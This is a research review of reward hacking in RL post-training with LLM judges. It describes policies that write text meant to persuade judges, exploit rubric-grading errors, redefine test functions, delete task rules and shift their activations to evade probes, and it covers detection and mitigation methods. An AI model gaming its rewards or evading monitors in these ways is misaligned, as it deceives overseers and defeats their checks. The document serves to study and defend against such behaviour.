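A judge that reasons before it scores is usually more accurate on a fixed set of answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that advantage holds when a model trains against the judge. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which rated answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of various sizes on about 164,000 of its ratings. Some of these judges learned to print a rating straight away. Others learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning before giving a rating, then went through a round of GRPO that mostly taught them to keep to the format.

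Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on prompts that the judges hadn't trained on. The reward was the expected score over the ten possible ratings. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on 32 A100 processors. Running a reasoning judge required another 32 processors.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge before policy training (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100), and what the reference judge's scores then did:

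| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the reference judge | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| Qwen3-4B, learned to reason by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Same hacking pattern |
| Qwen3-4B, copied the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| Qwen3-8B, copied the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

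Agreement barely predicted which runs would go wrong. A developer choosing a judge by agreement would have preferred the 14B judge without reasoning to the 4B judge with it. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point but led to opposite results. Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy had badly hacked its judge by the end. KL penalties of four strengths didn't prevent this with the 14B judge.

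The longer the 8B judge reasoned before each rating, the better the policy trained against it, according to the reference judge. The three versions compared wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens before each rating.

The reference judge's scores climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then shot up. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one Llama policy and found that it had consistently stopped doing the task and instead wrote text designed to convince the judge that its answer deserved a top score. The judging prompt already included an instruction to give a very low rating to anything written to win a high one, and rewriting the prompt to target this exact trick made no difference.

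The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, where the baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8B Llama policy won 89.6% of the comparisons, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5. On the harder technical prompts, where the baseline is o3-mini, it won only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts.

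The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, so a trick that fooled them would probably fool the reference judge too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in training. The exploit seems hard to find. The two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, and the jump came only after hundreds of thousands of rollouts, as one would expect of a pattern that the policy rarely produces at first. A 300-step run would have ended with a rising curve and no obvious problem. It is also unclear whether the slow gains before the jump were real improvements, because the main measure throughout was a judge that the policy later fooled.

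### When a weak judge applies a rubric

A rubric ought to leave less room for persuasion, because the judge has to look for particular facts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted criteria. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct policy with GRPO and compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in score had to come from the judging.

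To measure the damage, they looked only at credit that the policy had just learned to earn. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge accepts it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

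If the policy gains credit for 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject 8 of them, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credit excludes most of the mistakes the judge already made on the untrained policy. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the rate conservative.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
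|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, about two thirds of the policy's new credit was for criteria that no panel judge would have credited. The number of wrongly credited criteria also grew, so a drop in genuine gains alone can't explain the rise in this share. The strong judge made mistakes throughout too, but they didn't become a larger share of the new credit.

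HealthBench uses criteria from physicians, so it provides a check separate from the training rubrics. When the medical policy was trained against the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. When it was trained against the strong judge, its score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

GPT-5.4 then described why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of mistake were about equally common:

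- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. An answer that names a drug might get credit for "names the drug and explains the dose".
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The judge credits a claim or an explanation that the answer never states, because it seems to follow from the rest.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

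The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions, and the mix barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more mistakes of the same types to exploit, but no new types. Splitting compound criteria before training would probably prevent some of these mistakes with little effort, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't try it.

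### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the *self-internalisation gap*. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt and samples answers, 10 per question in their runs. The policy then computes how probable each answer is with the rubric hidden and with it in view:

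gap = average of [log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer | question and rubric)], per token

The gap starts below zero because the answers are more probable when the rubric is in the prompt. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. These answers make a good target because the panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it, while training under the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above about 0.38.

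In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In the weak judge's medical run, both peaked at step 250, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end. The pattern also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

In those three medical runs, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest lost 0.45% to 1.81%. By this measure, stopping late did modest harm, and much of the benefit of stopping at the peak is the compute saved. The method also assumes that the rubric is right. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap will keep closing as the policy learns to produce them.

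### When the rubric itself is incomplete

That turned out to matter. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had happened:

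| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and nobody retrained the policy with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline goes away.

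The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. Their prompt told them to score conciseness separately and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions explain some of the drop. But factual correctness also fell, and overall scores fell with each of the three models as the only judge.

After medical training against the strong judge, the model's HealthBench score rose by nearly half, even though its overall ratings fell. Like the training rubric, HealthBench's criteria mostly reward content (76.1% of the weight), so longer, fuller answers score well on both for some of the same reasons. An outside benchmark can miss the same flaws as a training rubric even if the two have no text in common. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench's own prompts without a rubric, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

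### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

The experiments so far rely on models for most of their measurements. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, by Haosen Wang, uses GSM8K because school arithmetic problems have right answers. Wang first trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions. He then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps against judges that were given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Each judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward came from its probabilities for "yes" and "no". Wang ran 12 pairings of policy and judge, two to four times each, and tested the policies on 200 held-out problems.

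Some of the results after 150 steps:

| Policy | Source of reward | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
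| 1.5B | True labels | 61% → 65% | – |

No pairing raised mean accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point, yet the judge's acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Training against the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, neither helped nor hurt accuracy, but accuracy collapsed with weaker judges. Individual runs gained up to 0.085, so the experiment doesn't rule out small benefits.

A flat result could also mean that these policies had nothing left to learn from this recipe, so Wang repeated the training with true labels as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges had limited its progress. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which could be chance, so its lack of progress under the judges is only weak evidence about them.

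Accuracy on the training rollouts was misleadingly encouraging. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. But rollouts are sampled randomly, whereas the held-out test always took the policy's most likely next token. In the four pairings that Wang checked, training had mostly concentrated the policy's samples on answers it already favoured, without improving its arithmetic. The same thing happened early in the runs with true labels, so it is an effect of the training method rather than a sign of hacking.

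### The judge's quality or the gap between judge and policy

Researchers disagree about what determines the size of the damage. Kenton and colleagues hold that it is the capability gap, with hacking getting worse as the policy becomes more capable than its judge. Intuitively, a judge that can't solve a problem has to go by how the solution looks, and a more capable policy is better at making a wrong solution look right. Others hold that the damage depends on the judge's own weaknesses, more or less regardless of which policy exploits them.

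Telling these apart requires pairings with similar gaps but different judges, which Wang set out to build. For wrong answers that a judge would originally have rejected, he measured the share it was accepting by steps 101 to 150. That share ranged from 0.37 to 0.99 and was lower for judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a correlation of −0.69 with their AUC, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero.

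The timing in two pre-specified comparisons also went against the gap account. In one, the 0.5B policy faced a judge 6.3 times its size, and the 1.5B policy faced one 4.9 times its size. If a larger lead protected the judge, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long as the 1.5B policy to fool its judge, but it got halfway at about step 26, and the 1.5B policy at about step 90. A judge's size alone is also a poor guide to its quality. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

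Other experiments held the judge fixed and varied the size of the policy, which made little difference. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised about equally. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak judge, the exploitation rate started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 shows that a policy doesn't have to be more capable than a judge to exploit it.

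The gap account has survived partly because it has not had a fair test. All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, and the exception, a 0.6B model, solved about as many problems as the policy. Wang also had only 12 pairings, too few to formally separate the two explanations. Kenton and colleagues studied a policy that overtook its judge, and found that hacking came faster when they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. But these changes made the judge worse both in absolute terms and relative to the policy, so both accounts predict the result.

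The two accounts may also overlap more than the dispute suggests, because a judge's quality depends on which policy's answers it grades. The Qwen2.5 1.5B judge had an AUC of 0.740 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.677 on the larger one's. Llama 3.2 3B's AUC dropped from 0.762 to 0.697. The measure of quality therefore already includes some of the gap, and a judge can get worse as the policy improves during training, even if the judge itself doesn't change. A developer should retest the judge during training on labelled answers from the current policy. Even then, a good average can hide important differences between judges, as Liu and colleagues' nearly identical agreement scores show.

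*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) instead emphasizes whether the judge works out its own answer before using the policy's. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about GSM8K answers, in a format that left no room for written reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers, and 55% of the wrong answers passed when three judges all had to agree.

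The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt asked it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems. This method requires answers short enough to match, so it wouldn't have helped with the essays and advice in the other experiments.

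### Where judge rewards have worked

Zhou's analysis also helps to explain why some policies do improve. The judge's acceptance rate exceeds true accuracy by

(1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

and this can never be more than 1 − accuracy. A policy that is usually right has few wrong answers for the judge to reward. When the policy in Zhou's experiments could write out its reasoning, it started at 83.6% accuracy, and the excess after training was 8.6 points instead of 73.5.

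*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the clearest success. Its judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, outputs the probability that an answer is correct. This probability is averaged over both orders of the options, then adjusted with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers, so that about 80% of the answers rated 0.8 should be right. After 100 steps of training with this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key. A random reward added only 0.65 points, so the effect of training on any reward at all doesn't explain the gain.

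These are the experiments with answer keys side by side:

| Experiment | Policy's accuracy at the start | Judge | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | 72% | Calibrated 27B model | +4.65 points |
| Kenton and colleagues | Just under 67% | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | About +6 points at the peak, then a decline |
| Wang, larger policy | 61% | Qwen2.5 7B | +3.4 points at best, none by the end |
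| Wang, smaller policy | 33% | Qwen2.5 7B | +2.6 points at best, none by the end |
| Zhou | 21% | The policy itself | −0.7 points |

Policies that started out answering mostly correctly gained more, and a strong, well-informed judge also seems to help. But the models, problems and training methods differ, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes. Agnihotri and Kapoor varied problem difficulty within one set-up. When they trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the gain shrank to 1.9 points. The judge had become overconfident, giving an average probability of 28% to answers that were right 17% of the time.

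The judge's size and skill, rather than its calibration, could account for most of the result. Agnihotri and Kapoor had predicted that their judge would train a better policy than the same base model read in the ordinary way, and they rate that hypothesis as only partly supported. Their company built the judge, and their 100-step run was short compared with Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the worst behaviour appeared after step 700.

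Giving the judge information that the policy lacks is another way to widen its lead over the policy. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), reference answers raised the average accuracy of 11 judges from 72.3% to 79.1%, and smaller models benefited more. Rubrics drafted from reference answers work in a similar way, which may be why *Rubrics as Rewards* found gains on a test with an answer key. Better criteria can also help. The method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) repeatedly breaks down vague criteria and filters out redundant ones, and its gains carried over to HealthBench-Hard and another benchmark outside training. However, Zhang and colleagues, who studied judges by the training results they produce, found that batching judgements to reduce the number of judge calls generally made both the verdicts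 and the resulting policies worse.

For open-ended work, firm evidence of improvement is scarce because few teams ask people to judge the results. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports and evaluated it more carefully than most, using benchmarks and judges that had no part in training. In a blinded comparison of 30 pairs of reports, human evaluators preferred its report 12 times and a rival model's 8 times, and called 10 ties. Even a decisive win would not have shown how much the judge's rewards improved the model, because the rival was another model trained for the same task, not the same model before training.

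## Watching the run and correcting the reward

A developer needs measurements other than the training judge's score to decide when to intervene in a run. Most add little to the cost.

### What to log and how often

The training program can record several figures at every step with almost no extra computation. They include the reward (split into its terms), the average answer length, the share of answers that reach the token limit, and the *gradient norm*, which is the size of the weight change computed from a batch of rewards.

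Answer length alone can show that a run is failing. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on science rubrics, and late in the run every answer reached the length limit. The answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content.

A reference judge is too expensive to run at every step. Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade answers to held-out prompts every 20 steps. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much, so if each check grades as many answers as one training step, the checks cost about as much in total as the training judge.

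In the medical run, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same held-out prompts climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. The widening matters more than the size of the gap, because a constant difference in strictness could explain why the reference judge gave lower scores throughout, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

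The gradient norm can give an early warning of reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw it rise just as a small Qwen policy began to exploit its judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that the direction of the updates also changes much more in hacking runs than in clean ones. But the norm can also spike when a policy is learning quickly, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could stay low if the policy settles on a broad, stable exploit. A jump therefore doesn't prove hacking, but it is a reason to run the reference judge at once.

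People also have to read some answers, because counters only detect shortcuts that someone thought to count. A reasonable routine is to read about 20 of the highest-scoring answers every 20 to 50 steps and compare them with high-scoring answers from early in the run. A list of phrases that have become much more common since then helps the reader find possible shortcuts.

### Finding the step at which hacking starts

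To study the start of hacking, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a test environment with a deliberately flawed judge. One Qwen3.5-27B judge grades the answer normally, and a second looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

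They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which two measurements, each smoothed over five steps, both pass their thresholds. The first measurement is the average gap between the training reward and the clean score, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers earn it. The second is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, with thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The 12 combinations of thresholds can give different steps, so they take the most common step as the onset and use the earliest and latest as its range.

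Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four features on two tasks, and six of the eight runs led to hacking:

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health advice | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
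| Following instructions | A fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. The policy adopted features earlier when they tended to accompany good answers, possibly because the reward for real quality reinforced them too. The two runs without hacking rewarded blessing phrases in instruction following and a fixed structure in health advice. The policy probably wrote these too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, though it might have done so in a longer run.

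In five of the six hacking runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, so a developer who checks every 100 steps could miss most of the rise. A developer could also easily miss the damage by using the wrong benchmark. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, against 33.3 for one trained without the bonus, but it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers (10.5 against 8.5).

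### An agent that reads the logs

An ordinary run has no clean score, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the onset without one. Their agent gets the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards. It compares early and late answers and proposes a shortcut the model may have learned. It then counts how often the shortcut appears at several checkpoints and searches more closely around the point where the count rises.

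With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Four of the estimates fell within the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps on average with the same model. A simpler monitor that judged 16 checkpoints one at a time found no hacking in three of the six runs. The specialised agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly five cents.

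These results come from finished logs, where the agent could start from late answers in which the shortcut was obvious. Detection during a live run is harder. All six runs also contained hacking, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate. The agent sometimes identified when a problem began but got its cause wrong. For example, it placed the onset of "feel free to ask" closings to within five steps, but labelled the problem as growing length. Someone should therefore confirm the cause before changing the reward.

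The same search works by hand if the auditor looks at the middle of the run. An exploratory version of the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed one onset at step 631 instead of 116.

### Penalising what a monitor flags

Once a developer knows what the hack looks like, the obvious correction is to have a monitor flag it and subtract points. Bad behaviour that the monitor misses still earns the same reward as before. The penalty can therefore remove the behaviour if the policy can't easily find an undetected version, but otherwise it trains the policy to avoid detection. Researchers have found both outcomes.

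The coding experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, mostly show the policy learning to evade its monitor. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could earn full marks by redefining the function that ran the tests. The monitor was either a Qwen3 235B judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. With a simple penalty based on either monitor, most of the ten runs still ended in hacking. In training against the judge, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge more likely to miss a hack. In training against the probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe already missed, then shifted its internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's score.

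Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, got a similar result with Qwen3-8B. The task was to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each given number once, and the policy returned both its solution and the test file. The monitor flagged only the replacement of tests with ones that always pass. A penalty eliminated that hack, but in about 26% of rollouts the policy then deleted the rule about using each number once. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues described earlier, a penalty left the hacking rate unchanged, but the monitor stopped detecting the hacks.

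Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time but made their mistakes at random. These suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the policy had no pattern to exploit. An imperfect monitor can be enough if it makes a hack earn less on average than an honest attempt. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the policy solves 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of its honest attempts.

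By the same arithmetic, hacking becomes the better choice once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of hacks. That threshold rises to 90% if the policy solves only 20% of the problems and falls to about 61% if it solves 49%. A penalty can therefore work with a weaker monitor when the problems are easier. Easier problems also made hacking less frequent without any monitor, since all the runs on the hard problems led to hacking but only 60% of those on the easiest set did.

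Better-designed interventions reduced reward hacking in two other environments. In one, the policy answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, and it earned partial credit for agreeing when the patient was wrong. In the other, it wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. Wong and colleagues made the monitors flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. When they used probes, they dropped flagged rollouts from training instead of penalising them. In the medical environment, agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe only by 9.

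The size of the penalty matters too. With light penalties, hacking still increased the reward. In the coding environment, the heaviest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's score, caused 40% of runs to produce almost only wrong answers.

The two sets of results are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the policy can learn the monitor's blind spots. It is still unknown how common learnable blind spots are in practice, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, and Wong and colleagues studied one small model with loopholes they knew in advance. A developer who uses a penalty should therefore keep a second detector out of training and regularly measure what share of current hacks the training monitor catches. A falling number of flags is not enough to show that hacking has declined. In the arithmetic experiment, a developer who relied on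 the training reward and the monitor would have chosen a policy that hacked in 28% of its rollouts.

### Confining the hack to removable parameters

GRAFT, the method that Ward and colleagues propose, uses the monitor without letting it affect the reward:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to discard.
2. The policy answers with both sets active and receives its ordinary reward.
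3. A flagged rollout updates only the discard set, at double strength. Any other rollout updates both sets.
4. The policy also practises on a task without loopholes, using only the keep set, so that this set learns to work alone.
5. After training, the developer deletes the discard set.

The doubling makes up for the updates that the keep set misses. Without it, flagged behaviour would be reinforced less, so the monitor would in effect penalise it.

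In the arithmetic task, the full model used the trivial-test trick in up to 38% of rollouts. After the deletion, hacks of all kinds fell to 1.6%, below the starting rate of 4.7%, and the policy solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than at the start. The hacks the monitor couldn't detect never became common, probably because the policy already had an easy trick that earned reward. When Ward and colleagues updated both sets of neurons on every rollout and then deleted one, the policy still hacked about 22% of the time, so deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

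They also trained a much smaller model in six toy environments. In one, the reward code gave extra points for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". A penalty taught the model to write "indeed" consistently. GRAFT largely avoided this. Across the six environments, it often reduced hacking considerably, even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could detect.

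The extra neurons increase the 8-billion-parameter model's size by about 0.7%. A larger drawback is that useful skills can end up in the discard set, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. GRAFT also fails if the policy hacks on every rollout, because there are then no honest answers to learn from. In one toy environment, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left a hacking rate of about 60%. Ward and colleagues used only simple rule-based monitors in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how well GRAFT works with a language-model judge.

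The blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tested a method that uses a direction in the model's activations, rather than labelled hacks, to decide how to route updates. In an easy environment this reduced hacking to zero, but so did using a direction that distinguishes vampires from werewolves. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method had identified hacking.

### Changing the rubric at every step

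Rubric Dropout needs no monitor. At each step, the program ignores a random share of the criteria when it computes the reward, but always keeps at least three. All rollouts for a prompt use the same subset because GRPO compares them with each other. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well on most subsets. The judge already grades the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

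These are the reference judge's scores on held-out prompts:

| Policy and subject | Best score, full rubric | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

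Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In every row, the best checkpoint from the ordinary run scores higher than the late average with dropout. A developer who can find that checkpoint gains more by stopping there than by using dropout, although picking the best of many noisy scores slightly overstates its quality.

Most of these figures come from single runs and may not be reliable, since results varied in the one experiment that was repeated. The 4B medical policy averaged 26.2% and 23.1% in two runs with dropout, compared with 23.2% in the ordinary run. The 7-point gain for the 8B science policy is more convincing, but that experiment was not repeated. Dropping 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none in the one setting where Yang and colleagues tried it.

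Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. This raised late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons, though in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs it lowered the score by about a point.

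### Steering away from narrow exploits

An exploit often depends on exact details, such as a particular arrangement of brackets, so a small change in the policy can make the reward collapse. *Gradient regularisation* steers training away from such narrow peaks by subtracting a penalty for steepness:

objective = expected reward − γ × (gradient norm)²

γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to move towards flatter regions.

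Ackermann and colleagues trained two policies on GSM8K. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, had access to the correct answer. The table shows test accuracy, with a rule-based reward for comparison:

| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
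| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The method rescued the larger policy from near-total collapse and beat the KL penalty in every column. But it did not make the weak judge as good as the rules.

The second gradient adds little time. In a similar experiment, each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so each step took only about 1% longer. The developer also has to tune the strength.

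The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text well. The method could also favour an exploit that works across many wordings, such as confident prose that a judge always overrates. It is therefore safer to use the method alongside the reference judge than to replace the judge with it.

### Retraining or replacing the judge

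A developer can also train the grader on new examples of the hack or switch to a stronger grader. In their original method, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons as the policy changed, but new labels take time and money.

A replacement judge may share the old one's weaknesses. In three of the coding runs by Wong and colleagues, the Qwen monitor's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and three other judges that had played no part in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same policies' outputs. Starting with a stronger monitor helped. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, against 12.7% with Qwen3 235B, even though the two monitors had looked about equally accurate beforehand.

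Retraining worked best when the training run was then restarted. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three hacked runs and repeated those runs with the same data order. None of the repeated runs led to hacking, and the policy didn't shift its activations to evade the probe. With seven new data orders, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the policy did learn to shift its activations. The method also requires at least one hacked run to train the probe on, which is expensive for a large model.

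The judge should never change within a GRPO group. After switching judges, the developer should rescore saved answers from earlier checkpoints with the new judge. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether a jump in the reward curve came from the policy or the judge.

### Stopping early and rolling back

Stopping early needs only saved checkpoints and a trustworthy measure of quality. In the 8B medical run, stopping at step 240 would have kept the best score and saved 360 steps. A simple rule is to save a checkpoint at every reference check, stop when the score has stayed below its best for three checks in a row, and return to the best checkpoint. The self-internalisation gap could provide a stopping signal between checks without judge calls.

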